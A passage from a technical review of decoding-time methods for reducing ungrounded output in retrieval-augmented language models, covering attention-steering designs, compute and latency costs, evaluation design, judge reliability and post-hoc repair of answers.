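The edit is also small. Even at full strength, if 16 heads share the bias equally, each gets 0.0625, which raises the attention of a head already placing 60 percent on the passage to 61.5 percent. Such a small change should protect fluency, but the size of the reported effects is then surprising.

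COMPASS ranks heads by giving 70 percent of the weight to how useful a head was to the detector and 30 percent to how strongly it already attends to the passage. But a head can be useful to the detector because more attention to the passage goes with *ungrounded* text, as with the negative weights in the lookback classifier. GAME would reduce such a head's attention to the passage, while COMPASS can only increase it.

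The reported reductions in the rate of ungrounded output are as follows:

| Model | Dataset | Reduction, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | XSum | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RAGTruth | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HaluEval (questions and summaries) | 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth | 4.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | RAGTruth | 5.8 |
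| Mistral-7B | RAGTruth | 4.9 |

*COMPASS* does not give the starting rates, the number of test examples or any margin of error, so we cannot tell how large these reductions are in relative terms or which of them could be due to chance. The number of unsupported spans per 100 tokens fell by 11 to 22 percent and the output shared more short phrases with the passage, but both changes would occur if the model copied more from the passage.

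A bigger gap is that the paper gives results only against the unmodified model, although it also lists chunk selection with the lookback classifier, contrastive decoding and scaling of random heads as baselines. It calls the method competitive with lookback-guided selection without reporting results for that comparison. It also lists tests without the controller and without the classifier but gives no figures for them. There is therefore no evidence that the control loop does better than a small constant bias.

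### Checking that the timing matters

*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system for describing pictures, includes the missing kind of control. Its detector was trained on attention to the picture, the prompt and the text so far. When the detector signals a risk, the system turns on contrastive decoding, which works like context-aware decoding but compares the model's probabilities with those from a distorted input.

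Hu and colleagues tested the detector's timing on 100 pictures, averaging over five kinds of contrastive decoding with two 8-billion-parameter models. Without correction, 37.0 percent of captions mentioned an object that was not there. Correcting every token lowered this to 36.4 percent, while correcting only the tokens the detector selected lowered it to 32.4 percent. The detector selected about 70 percent of tokens. Correcting a random 70 percent gave 36.9 percent, so the benefit came from correcting at the right moments and not just from correcting less often. In larger tests, the detector prevented about 60 percent of the cases in which constant correction had made a caption worse, though some captions also mentioned fewer of the real objects.

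Their measurements also suggest that more attention to the source is not always better. Before the model named an object that wasn't in the picture, its attention to the picture was lower than normal in the early layers but higher in the middle and deep ones. If the same pattern holds for retrieved text, strengthening attention only in the upper half of the model, as COMPASS does, may be the wrong remedy for some errors.

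Attention can also be a poor trigger for these changes when the rule is too simple. *SAGE* (2026), which also works on images, strengthens or spreads out attention depending on how it compares with a separate map of the regions relevant to a concept. Replacing that comparison with a fixed cut-off on attention alone raised the share of captions with invented objects from 21–26 percent to 38–54 percent across five models.

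### Amplifying what the heads have found

The next design does not change the attention weights, but it changes how much the attention heads' outputs contribute. Each transformer layer also has a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes each position separately and seems to hold much of the knowledge from training. The heads and the FFN both add their outputs to the hidden state. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) measured the two contributions in Llama models and used the measurements to build a detector and a correction method called Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF).

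The detector computes a risk score for each token from two quantities. The first is the similarity between the token's final hidden state and those of the 10% of context tokens that an attention head attends to most. It is measured for "copying heads", which tend to pass on the tokens they attend to. The second is how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's provisional prediction of the next token. The risk score falls with greater similarity and rises with larger changes from the feed-forward layers.

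If the score exceeds a threshold, AARF multiplies the outputs of the copying heads by one constant and those of the chosen feed-forward layers by another, then recomputes the prediction. The constants were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly, a second set of tasks with accurate context.

Sun and colleagues amplified the heads' output because the heads had usually attended to the right part of the document. In 77.5 percent of the ungrounded cases they examined, GPT-4o rated the part with the most attention as relevant to the error. The model had apparently picked up the information and then lost it in later processing. If so, GAME and COMPASS address the less common failure, since they change where the heads attend.

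Increasing attention may help even when a head already attends to the right words. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found that models that answered from memory still attended strongly to the conflicting answer in the context, and that increasing this attention could make them give that answer instead.

To test cause and effect, Sun and colleagues also replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise and made the output of five feed-forward layers ten times as large. Each change hurt the prediction of grounded responses more than the same change to neighbouring heads or layers. This shows that these parts matter to grounded text, but disrupting a part doesn't show that strengthening it would help.

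The evidence for AARF itself is limited. GPT-4o compared AARF's answers with the unmodified model's on both datasets, for Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and the paper reports GPT-4o's preferences in a single chart. Sun and colleagues conclude that AARF reduces ungrounded content "to a certain extent". GPT-4o's instructions labelled the two answers "AARF" and "Baseline", put AARF first and discouraged ties, all of which could have influenced its preferences. The paper reports no count of ungrounded statements and no measure of fluency or length.

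AARF could make the model's text less fluent. For Llama 3 8B on RAGTruth, the token-level detector used 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward layers. If AARF edited those same 30 layers, it cut their output to a fifth of normal whenever it acted.

### Using attention without editing it

Dynamic attention-guided context decoding, from Huang and colleagues, uses the model's attention to adjust the probabilities of the next token, without changing the attention itself. It needs only one pass. Unlike the lookback score, it can rank single tokens, because it tracks which words in the passage the heads attend to. When the heads focus on "Lopes", the method makes "Lopes" more likely to come next.

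A logistic classifier, trained on 100 examples, identifies the context tokens the model is using from their share of the attention in ten heads. The new score for each possible next token is

P′ = P + α · H · U

where P is its original probability and U its share of the attention-based score. H is the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is a constant, set to 4 for chat models. Only tokens already in the top ten can gain.

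Suppose the model gives "Adeyemi" a probability of 0.40 and "Lopes" 0.30, with H at 0.3 and U for "Lopes" at 0.5. The method adds 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6 to "Lopes", which puts it well above "Adeyemi". If the model had been confident, with 0.90 for "Adeyemi", 0.05 for "Lopes" and H at 0.05, the bonus would be 0.1 and "Adeyemi", the answer from memory, would stay. The rule leaves confident answers alone whether they are right or wrong, and confident errors are the ones that resampling is least likely to fix.

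The results fit that limitation. Across seven question sets with documents, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 46.6 to 59.5 percent for the base version of Mistral-7B, but only from 57.0 to 59.0 percent for the version trained to follow instructions. The two Llama 2 chat models gained 0.6 and 1.4 points, and the smaller one lost 2.5 points on TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the greater confidence of instruction-tuned models, which most systems use. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) similarly uses a technique from text watermarking to raise the probability of tokens that the context supports.

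A system can also use the prompt to direct the model to the relevant text. *On Mechanistic Circuits* used one attention head to find the part of the passage behind an answer, then added that part to the prompt as a hint. Vicuna and Llama 3 8B followed the context better with the hint than with plain prompting or context-aware decoding.

### When the edit raises its own score

Editing can produce text that the model would hardly ever sample, which is its main advantage over selection. Selection draws every candidate from the model's normal probabilities, a safeguard that editing lacks. An edited model can write nonsense that it would never otherwise write, and it may follow a misleading passage more readily. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) therefore tests how such edits affect fluency, unrelated tasks, answers from memory and resistance to misleading context.

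There is a less visible cost when the detector reads the same attention that the edit has changed. Take the earlier candidate "9.3 million tonnes of cargo", which contradicts the port's report. Its lookback ratios were 0.45 and 0.48, and the two-head classifier gave it 0.41. Now add a bias of 1 towards the context in head A and away from it in head B. A bias of β on every context token changes a ratio r to

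r′ = r · eᵝ ÷ (r · eᵝ + 1 − r)

The ratios become 0.69 and 0.25, and the score rises to 0.74. This is above a threshold of 0.7 and close to the correct candidate's 0.75, but the text is still "9.3 million tonnes". In a real model, the edit would also change the attention in later layers, but its direct effect always pushes the score up because the classifier's weights set the directions of the edit.

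This weakens the last two steps of GAME. A rewritten chunk may pass because the text is better, because the bias moved the ratios, or both. When no attempt passes, GAME keeps the one with the highest score, and the bias favors the edited attempts over the original.

In *COMPASS*, a bias of b on the passage raises the detector's input, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), by exactly b. The published loop measures attention while the bias is active and does not subtract it. The estimated risk can therefore fall, and the controller can reduce its intervention, even if the text has not improved.

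Work on hidden states has run into the same problem. *RAPTOR* (2026) adjusts a model's hidden states until a probe's output is above 0.9999 or below 0.0001, and it almost always reaches this target. Reaching the target does not guarantee good text, so the paper uses a separate model to judge the output without knowing which version it came from.

A signal can also predict a property without controlling it (*Representation Without Control*, 2026), so the best detector is not necessarily the best guide for an edit. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), ordinary probes relied partly on directions in the hidden state that had little effect on the output. Restricting the probes to influential directions made them much better for steering and lowered their median detection accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent.

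This doesn't undermine GAME's ten-point gain on XSum, because GPT-4o judged the finished summaries without using attention. But the system can't rely on its own score to tell which rewrites worked. A simple precaution is to switch off the edit and have the model reread the new chunk before scoring it. In the example, "9.3 million tonnes" would then fail because its score would return to 0.41. Rereading also replaces the hidden states stored during the edited run, which would otherwise affect the scores of later chunks. It doesn't help with errors that the detector misses in ordinary text. Those require a checker that reads the passage and the rewritten chunk instead of using attention.

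## Estimating compute, delay and access

Every design described so far either generates text that it may discard or does extra work on each token. The number of tokens the model generates largely determines how much compute a design uses, but because a GPU can generate several candidates at once, the delay depends on how many steps must run one after another.

### A cost model for a 200-token answer

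If an answer has T tokens and the decoder samples k candidates for every chunk, the model generates

tokens = k × T

If the decoder rewrites only flagged chunks, the model generates

tokens = T × (1 + f × r)

In these formulas, f is the share of chunks that the detector flags, and r is the average number of retries for a flagged chunk. The table applies them to an answer of 25 chunks of eight tokens each, assuming the detector flags 20 percent of the chunks.

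| Design | Tokens generated | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 200 | 200 |
| Eight candidates for every chunk | 1,600 | 200 if parallel, 1,600 if not |
| One retry for each flagged chunk | 240 | 240 |
| Up to four retries, each failing half the time | 275 | 275 |
| Eight new candidates for each flagged chunk | 520 | 240 if parallel, 520 if not |

Sampling eight candidates for every chunk generates almost seven times as many tokens as one retry per flagged chunk, but it can finish sooner. At each step, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. It can apply each weight it reads to all eight candidates, so on an otherwise idle GPU a step with eight candidates takes only a little longer than a step with one. Retries can't overlap like this, because each one depends on the score of the previous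 attempt. On a busy server, the eight candidates take up capacity that could serve other users.

The candidates can also share the model's stored results for the context. Llama-2-7B stores about 0.5 MB for each token it has processed, so a 2,000-token context takes up about 1 GB, and eight separate copies would take up about 8 GB. Reusing these results from one chunk to the next saves even more work. A decoder that started over for each of the 25 chunks would process 50,000 tokens of context instead of 2,000, even if the candidates for each chunk shared the stored results.

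Retries add little compute and delay only if the detector flags few chunks, and false alarms increase that number. The detector in the earlier threshold example would flag 26 percent of all chunks even if only 10 percent were ungrounded.

Faithfulness-oriented decoding (FOD) uses little compute at first, but its search can take as much as sampling eight candidates throughout. Suppose an answer has ten 20-token sentences, and the fourth scores too low. FOD writes four sentences greedily and deletes the last. It then samples three sentences in the next round and, if two drafts remain each time, six in each of the six rounds after that. In total, it generates 43 sentences, or 860 tokens, for a 200-token answer.

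SynCheck, the detector in FOD, also needs the model's probabilities without the context, which doubles the total to 1,720 tokens. This second pass can run alongside the first, but it may not need to run token by token, because SynCheck scores a sentence only once it is complete. The model could instead process the whole sentence without the context in a single pass. Context-aware decoding can't do this because it needs both sets of probabilities to pick each token.

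### Published running times

Wang and colleagues report that GAME, which rewrites flagged chunks with altered attention, is seven times as fast as "state-of-the-art baselines". They timed only one baseline, chunk selection with the lookback classifier. With Llama-2-7B, GAME took 2.69 seconds per XSum summary and chunk selection took 18.93 seconds. They ran the models with Hugging Face's Transformers library and say that one 80 GB A100 GPU is enough for all their experiments.

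The sevenfold gap is about what the formulas predict if the eight candidates ran one after another. For example, if GAME retried 14 percent of chunks once, the ratio would be 8 ÷ 1.14 = 7.0. If the candidates ran in parallel, the gap should have been much smaller. Wang and colleagues do not say how they ran the candidates or how many chunks GAME retried, so the speed-up may partly reflect how they implemented the baseline. They call GAME's overhead negligible, but they did not time ordinary decoding, so their figures don't show how much time GAME adds.

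For FOD, Wu and colleagues report about 30 seconds per answer with 7-billion-parameter models on two A6000 GPUs. They give no time for greedy decoding on the same machine. The figure isn't comparable with GAME's because the hardware differs and most of FOD's answers are longer than the single-sentence summaries in XSum.

Wu and colleagues argue that with one GPU for each of the six sampled sentences, FOD would be as fast as context-aware decoding. They do not account for the entailment checker, the time spent on the deleted sentence, or the wait in each round for the longest sampled sentence to finish.

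*COMPASS* needs no second pass because it reads attention from the pass that produces the current token and applies its correction at the next token. It still has to run its classifier and choose heads for every token. The paper describes this overhead as modest but not negligible, especially on smaller GPUs or with very long texts, and gives no timings.

### Reading attention and hidden states

An attention head's weights form a table with one row for each token being processed and one column for each token it can draw on. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention processes the scores in small blocks, keeping running totals and discarding each block, so it never stores the full table. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the full tables for a layer with 32 heads would need about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at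 16,000 to 32,000.

Many detectors were developed with slower software that stores the attention weights. Storing the full table of weights creates memory bottlenecks that slow generation, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *Attention backends*. In an earlier version of the documentation, Hugging Face states that requesting attention weights makes the library fall back from PyTorch's fast attention to the slower method.

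Memory is a problem mainly while the model reads the prompt. During generation, each step adds only one row of attention weights per head. For Llama-2-7B with a 2,000-token context, the new rows for all 1,024 heads take about 4 MB. A decoder could therefore use fast attention for the prompt and the slower method for the answer. Hugging Face's library can switch between them without reloading the model. Generation would still be slower than with fast attention throughout.

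Volodichev and colleagues avoid the slower method by collecting what the detector needs inside the fast one. The lookback ratio requires each head's total attention on the context, not the weight on every token. FlashAttention already keeps a running sum of e^(s − m) over all tokens, where s is a token's raw score and m is the highest score so far. They add a second sum that covers only the prompt:

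attention on the prompt = Σ over prompt e^(s − m) ÷ Σ over all tokens e^(s − m)

When a later block contains a higher score, the software rescales both sums to the new m. It needs to keep only one extra number per head for each answer token, however long the context is.

Volodichev and colleagues computed this total, along with the other statistics behind five published detectors, for every head of Qwen3-8B on an H100 GPU. Processing a prompt and a complete answer took 16 percent longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4 percent longer at 35,000. In one example of about 7,200 tokens, 785 of them in the answer, their method added 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB of memory. Storing the weights instead added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB.

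The choice of statistic also affects running time. In tests on a single layer, computing totals such as the one used in the lookback ratio added 1 to 30 percent to the layer's running time. Also measuring how much attention each token receives from the whole answer raised the increase to between 16 and 87 percent, because it requires a second pass over the scores.

This software isn't ready for guided decoding. It processes a complete answer in one call, and each call has a fixed overhead of 47 to 60 milliseconds, mostly from Python code. Calling it for every token would add 9 to 12 seconds to a 200-token answer, and calling it for every eight-token chunk would add 1.2 to 1.5 seconds. Volodichev and colleagues expect that compiled code could remove most of this overhead. They also think a token-by-token version is possible but have not built one.

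GAME and COMPASS must change the attention scores as well as read them. Hugging Face's library lets users add a bias to the scores through a mask, but its documented mask format applies the same bias to every head. Both systems treat heads differently, so they need a custom attention function.

Hidden states are easier to read because the model already computes them in full. In Llama-2-7B, one layer's hidden state for a token takes about 8 KB, regardless of context length. The main obstacle is getting hidden states out of the software that serves the model.

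vLLM, a widely used serving program, can save hidden states while a model runs. Its *Hidden State Extraction* recommends the feature for training other models and for offline analysis. The developers designed the feature to add no overhead to normal serving, since most deployments don't need hidden states. According to DMI's *Beyond Hidden States*, which promotes a rival tool, the feature writes the hidden states to files. Writing to files suits offline analysis better than a decoder that needs a score every few tokens.

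The plug-in *vLLM Hook* can read and change both attention patterns and activations. Its developers report that reading only the final position is much faster than using vLLM's own feature and takes no longer with a longer prompt. Reading only that position would be enough for a probe that uses the last token of each chunk, but not for one that averages over all tokens.

With a closed model, these signals have to come from an observer model, which can be small. In Volodichev and colleagues' tests, a full pass of Qwen3-0.6B over 2,000 tokens took less than 100 milliseconds.

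### The delay a user sees

Chat systems normally show text as the model writes it, but a guided decoder has to hold text back for as long as it might still delete it. If the model writes one token every 30 milliseconds, a decoder that checks eight-token chunks shows the first chunk after 240 milliseconds, or 480 if it needs one retry. A decoder that checks whole sentences shows a 20-token first sentence after 600 milliseconds, and one that checks only the finished 200-token answer shows nothing for 6 seconds. These figures exclude the time for reading the prompt and scoring.

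After the first chunk, users may not notice occasional retries. A person reading about four words a second takes more than a second to read eight tokens, and the model can write the next chunk several times in that period.

Decoders that backtrack have to withhold more text from the user. *DSVD* can delete the last ten tokens, so a token is safe to show only after ten more have followed it, a delay of 300 milliseconds. During its search, FOD can show only the sentences that its two drafts share, because either draft may become the answer. If the drafts in the ten-sentence example diverged immediately and shared no later sentences, the user would see three sentences and then wait at least 4.8 seconds for the rest.

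Token-Guard can rearrange segments when it assembles the answer, so it can't safely show any text before then. *COMPASS* never deletes text and can show every token immediately. The other systems could show provisional text and replace it later, but the user might read an error before it is replaced.

### Choosing a design

When the delay must be short and the GPUs have spare capacity, the best option is to choose among eight-token chunks sampled in parallel. The wait for each chunk is short and predictable, and this approach has better evidence than the other fast designs. Correcting attention without backtracking, as COMPASS does, could show text sooner, but the evidence that it works is much weaker.

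When compute is limited, one option is to rewrite only the flagged chunks, which takes about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute as ordinary decoding if the detector flags a fifth of them. Stopping at the first low-scoring sentence, which accounted for most of FOD's improvement, can take even less because the model never writes the rest of the answer. SynCheck's second pass and entailment checker would offset some of these savings, so a detector that needs less compute would be a better fit.

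With a closed model, guiding each chunk is rarely practical. A 200-token answer would take 25 requests, each including the context again. With a 2,000-token context, that is more than 50,000 input tokens. The interface must also be able to continue a partly written answer. It is simpler to request a complete answer, check it with an entailment checker or an observer model, then show it, withhold it or request another. However, the user has to wait for the whole answer and the check before seeing any text.

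## Testing whether the answers improved

The extra compute and delay are worthwhile only if the answers improve, and a detector's own scores don't measure that. The published experiments measured improvement in such different ways that their figures are hard to compare. A single test with common rules would make the comparison possible.

### Designing the test

A fair test of several systems could run as follows:

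1. **Fix the prompts and context.** Take questions from a source that played no part in training the detector. Retrieve the documents once and give every system the same ones. Include some questions that the documents don't answer, to catch both invented answers and needless refusals.
2. **Fix the compute.** Give each system the same budget, such as eight times the cost of greedy decoding, and count the work of detectors and checkers as well as the generated tokens.
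3. **Add controls.** Run greedy decoding, and also a decoder that picks a random candidate for each chunk. The random picker shows how much of a gain comes from sampling alone.
4. **Judge each statement.** Shuffle the answers, hide which system wrote them and split them into separate statements. A judge that had no part in building the detector then decides whether the context supports each one.
5. **Judge the writing.** Ask a second judge, who does not see the documents, which of two answers to the same question reads better.

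A system that rewrites only flagged chunks can't easily use eight times the compute, so the test should also compare it with versions of the other methods that use less compute, such as chunk selection with two candidates. The experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to equal compute among those published, because their reranking baseline drew as many samples as faithfulness-oriented decoding (FOD).

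The test should report ungrounded statements, grounded statements and writing quality separately. Suppose greedy decoding averages 6.0 grounded and 2.0 ungrounded statements per answer. One guided system averages 5.8 and 1.2, and another 3.0 and 0.6. Both guided systems have a grounded share of 83 percent, but the second produces only half as many grounded statements as greedy decoding. Trivial or repeated statements would inflate the grounded count, so it is better to list in advance the facts that a good answer needs and check how many appear.

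An evaluation should report refusals separately, because a system can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. Huang separates coverage (the share of questions answered), the error rate among answers, and the error rate over all questions. If a system answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, refusing half the questions at random would leave about 10 errors. The error rate over all questions would fall from 20 to about 10 percent, but the error rate among answers would stay at about 20 percent.

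The FACTS Grounding benchmark has some of these features. As Google DeepMind (2024) describes it, one judge rejects responses that don't properly address the request, and another then checks the rest against the document. Models from three companies act as judges over 1,719 examples. The first check stops a system from winning with evasive answers. However, the benchmark combines the results into one score, so it would not show whether a decoder had improved grounding or made answers less useful.

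### One result in different units

Chuang and colleagues describe their XSum result as a 9.6 percent reduction, but the figure is in percentage points. The share of summaries with ungrounded content fell from 51.0 to 41.4 percent. The relative reduction is 18.8 percent (9.6 ÷ 51.0).

| Result | Unit | Ungrounded before | Ungrounded after | Cut in points | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk selection, XSum | Summaries | 51.0% | 41.4% | 9.6 | 18.8% |
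| GAME, XSum | Summaries | 51.0% | 41.0% | 10.0 | 19.6% |
| FOD, Llama, six tasks | Statements | 39.3% | 30.3% | 9.0 | 22.9% |
| FOD, Mistral, six tasks | Statements | 38.1% | 33.2% | 4.9 | 12.9% |

FOD's result with Llama could also be described as a 15 percent relative rise in the grounded share, from 60.7 to 69.7 percent. In the same set of answers, the number of ungrounded statements per answer fell by about half because the answers became shorter.

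*COMPASS* reports a 4.2-point cut for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth but doesn't give the starting rate. The relative cut would be 8 percent if the starting rate were 50 percent, or 42 percent if it were 10 percent.

Rates for answers and statements don't convert so simply. If an answer has m statements, each ungrounded with probability q and independent of the others, then

P(answer contains an ungrounded statement) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

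With ten statements and q at 5 percent, 40 percent of answers contain an ungrounded statement. Lowering q to 4 percent reduces this to 34 percent. But if q starts at 40 percent, almost every answer contains an ungrounded statement, and lowering q to 30 percent only reduces the share to 97 percent. An improvement like FOD's might therefore barely show in a test that scores whole answers.

*COMPASS* also counts unsupported spans per 100 tokens. An answer with two such spans scores 2.0 at 100 tokens and 1.6 at 125 tokens, an apparent cut of 20 percent with the same number of unsupported spans. A span counts as unsupported only if it fails a factual check and shares no run of three to five words with the context, so a false claim that repeats a short phrase from the document could be missed.

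### How far to trust the judges

When Chuang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts, raters accepted 68 of 70 (97 percent), but with so few summaries the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 90 to 99 percent. The raters saw GPT-4o's verdict before deciding whether it was right, which may have made them more likely to agree. Asking people to judge the summaries before seeing GPT-4o's verdicts would be a stronger check.

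Random errors by the judge tend to shrink a measured gain. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 3 percent of good summaries and missed 3 percent of bad ones in both runs, a true gain of 10.2 points would appear as 9.6. Errors that favour one system are more serious. If 3 percent of verdicts were wrong in each run and every error favoured chunk selection, the errors would account for 6 of the 9.6 points. People should therefore check the judge on each system's output separately.

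In *COMPASS*, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the spans, and its labels matched human judgments on 93 of 100 (confidence interval about 86 to 97 percent). The paper does not report how many of the spans were grounded, which affects how impressive this agreement is. If 90 percent were grounded, a judge that called every span grounded would agree with people 90 percent of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

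κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Cohen's kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If people and the judge agree on 93 percent of spans, kappa is 0.86 when each calls half the spans grounded, but only 0.61 when each calls 90 percent grounded.

Other judges have done far worse. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from August 2026, compared three models' judgments with the human annotations in RAGTruth. Kappa was 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-32B, 0.20 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.03 for Gemma-2-27B. The annotators found nothing unsupported in 176 of the answers, but the three models flagged 74, 78 and 98 percent of those. Some of these flags may mark real errors that the annotators missed. Even so, a good result for one judge on one dataset is weak evidence that a different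 judge will be reliable on other data.

Giving the judge examples may help. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which shows the judging model a set of errors that people have marked, and reports that this substantially improves the evaluations.

### When one model labels the data and judges the answers

Chuang and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o, with the same prompt, to label the detector's training summaries and to judge the XSum results. If GPT-4o tends to miss wrong dates, the detector learns to treat them as grounded, the decoder keeps them, and GPT-4o misses them again when judging. The measured score can then rise even if the number of real errors doesn't fall. The hidden-state probes used the same labels and failed on XSum, which is evidence against this explanation, but only a different judge could rule it out.

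Wang and colleagues' GAME has the same problem, since GPT-4o both labelled the training chunks and judged the summaries. The Natural Questions results avoid this problem for both methods because scoring depends on matching accepted answers. The gains there were smaller, at 3.0 points for chunk selection and 2.0 for GAME, but the tasks also differ, so the smaller gains are not evidence of circularity.

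In *COMPASS*, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the training data and settled uncertain cases. The paper does not name the factual verifier used to produce its final scores, so that could also be Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Wu and colleagues separate labelling the training data from scoring the output more fully. People labelled the data for three of the six tasks, and an entailment model labelled it for the biographies. A different checker, partly based on Llama, then scored the decoder's output. FOD's gains are therefore less likely to come from mistakes shared by the labels and the checker, although the checker may have been too strict.

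The measured improvement in the repair experiment depended on which model judged the answers. A Qwen model decided which claims to delete. When the same model judged the results, the share of answers with ungrounded content fell by 39 percentage points, compared with 26 when Llama judged them and 4 when Gemma did. Gemma flagged nearly everything, which left little room for a measured drop. The gap between Qwen and Llama may be partly because Qwen made the same mistakes when deleting claims and judging the results, and partly because it agrees better with people.

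### How strong the numbers are

For two independent runs of n examples with success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

The standard error of the gain on XSum is the 2.2 points given earlier, so the gain of 9.6 points is about four standard errors. On Natural Questions, with 2,655 questions and rates of 71.2 and 74.2 percent, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the gain of 3.0 points is about two and a half. Chance alone would very rarely produce the gain on XSum and would only occasionally produce the one on Natural Questions.

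Both systems answered the same prompts, so the runs were not independent. A better analysis would count how many summaries went from bad to good and how many went from good to bad. If chunk selection fixed 146 summaries and spoiled 50, the gain would still be 9.6 points, but the standard error would fall to 1.4. The published totals do not include these counts.

The faithfulness score on MT-Bench rose by 0.19 on a ten-point scale over 50 questions. If the score changes on individual questions had a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error would be 0.21, which is larger than the gain. A gain of this size would need about 250 questions to reach two standard errors.

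These calculations leave out the random variation between detector training runs, which can't be measured from a single run. *Detecting and Repairing* trained detectors of two sizes five times each, changing only the random seed. One run at each size failed. The larger detector's best run had an F1 of 79.6, but its average advantage over the smaller one, excluding the failed runs, was 3.9 points, with an interval from −5.5 to 13.4. For guided decoding, it would be worth training several detectors and running the decoder with each.

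### Fluency and coherence

None of the main experiments scored the fluency of the finished system's answers from documents. The table shows what they measured instead.

| Work | Measured besides grounding | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | GPT-4's rating of overall quality on MT-Bench | Quality of the XSum summaries |
| Wang and colleagues | Word overlap with reference summaries, in a pilot without the detector | Quality of the full system's text |
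| Wu and colleagues | Number of statements | Fluency and coherence |
| *COMPASS* | Overlap with the context | Fluency, and grounded content lost |
| *Detecting and Repairing* | Text and claims kept | Fluency, completeness and helpfulness |

The MT-Bench rating comes closest to measuring fluency, but its instructions to GPT-4 mention helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, not fluency. It also covers conversations, and a decoder that doesn't make conversations worse could still write clumsy summaries.

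The omission matters because these systems can damage text in ways that a grounding score wouldn't measure. If FOD deletes the sentence about a shooting and keeps one about an acquittal, the documents may support every remaining statement, but the reader won't know what the trial was about. Chunk selection can also join two well-grounded fragments that don't follow from each other.

One partial check on systems that edit the model's computation is how well the edited model still predicts ordinary text. Huang cites an experiment in which changing the outputs of certain attention heads raised the share of true and informative answers from 30.5 to 42.3 percent. The model's average loss on web text also rose, from 2.16 to 2.41, which is equivalent to choosing among 11.1 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 8.7. This check doesn't work for methods that only select text, because they leave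 the model's probabilities unchanged, so someone has to read and compare the answers.

### Repairing the answer after writing

A test of guidance should also include the main alternative, which is to write the answer normally and repair it afterwards. *Detecting and Repairing* started with 2,700 RAGTruth responses. A detector based on Llama-2-13B flagged 916 of them, and human annotators had marked unsupported text in 740 of those. The system split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, and Qwen-2.5-32B estimated the probability that the source supported each one. It sent the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 to one of three kinds of repair:

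- **Deletion** removes the claim.
- **Replacement** puts in the closest matching text from the source, or deletes the claim if that text fails a check.
- **Rewriting** asks a smaller Qwen model for a corrected claim, then falls back on replacement and finally deletion.

The check rejects new text if it contains a number, date or name that is absent from the source, or if the 32-billion-parameter model still classifies it as unsupported. In one case, the original claim was that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the prison term and removed the date.

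The last three columns give the percentage of answers that each judge found to contain ungrounded content.

| Version | Text kept | Claims kept | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64.3% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | 74.8% | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80.1% | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

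All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, and the methods that kept more text left more ungrounded content. Part of the difference may be due to length, since a shorter answer gives a judge less to object to. Deleting the same number of claims at random would show how much of the difference length explains.

The amount of text kept is also a poor guide to quality. In one restaurant description, replacement swapped a claim about the ambience for a sentence about an overwhelming menu, and the measure counted this as content kept. Huang gives a similar warning about two older editors that worked from the same evidence. One improved support from the sources by 12.9 points but preserved the draft's original intent in only 16 percent of cases, while the other improved support by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90 percent.

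Among the claims that could be matched to human annotations, repair by deletion removed 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims (86 percent) and 1,549 of the 5,715 others (27 percent). Over its six tasks, FOD removed about 48 percent of Llama's ungrounded statements and lost about 28 percent of the grounded ones. Repair looks better on these figures, but the comparison is rough because the answers, models and labels all differ, and the repair figures cover only answers that a detector had already flagged.

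A stricter rule for deletion might do even better. With the published threshold, the system edited 83.5 percent of the flagged answers in which annotators had found no errors. Deleting only claims that scored below 0.1 would have removed 79 percent of the unsupported claims and 19 percent of the others.

Repair can't start until the answer is complete, and this version needs a 32-billion-parameter checker. But it works on text from closed models, and the checker can check a whole claim instead of a fragment. Until someone tests both approaches on the same prompts with equal compute, there is no good reason to assume guidance is better when the user can wait.

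### Starting rates in current models

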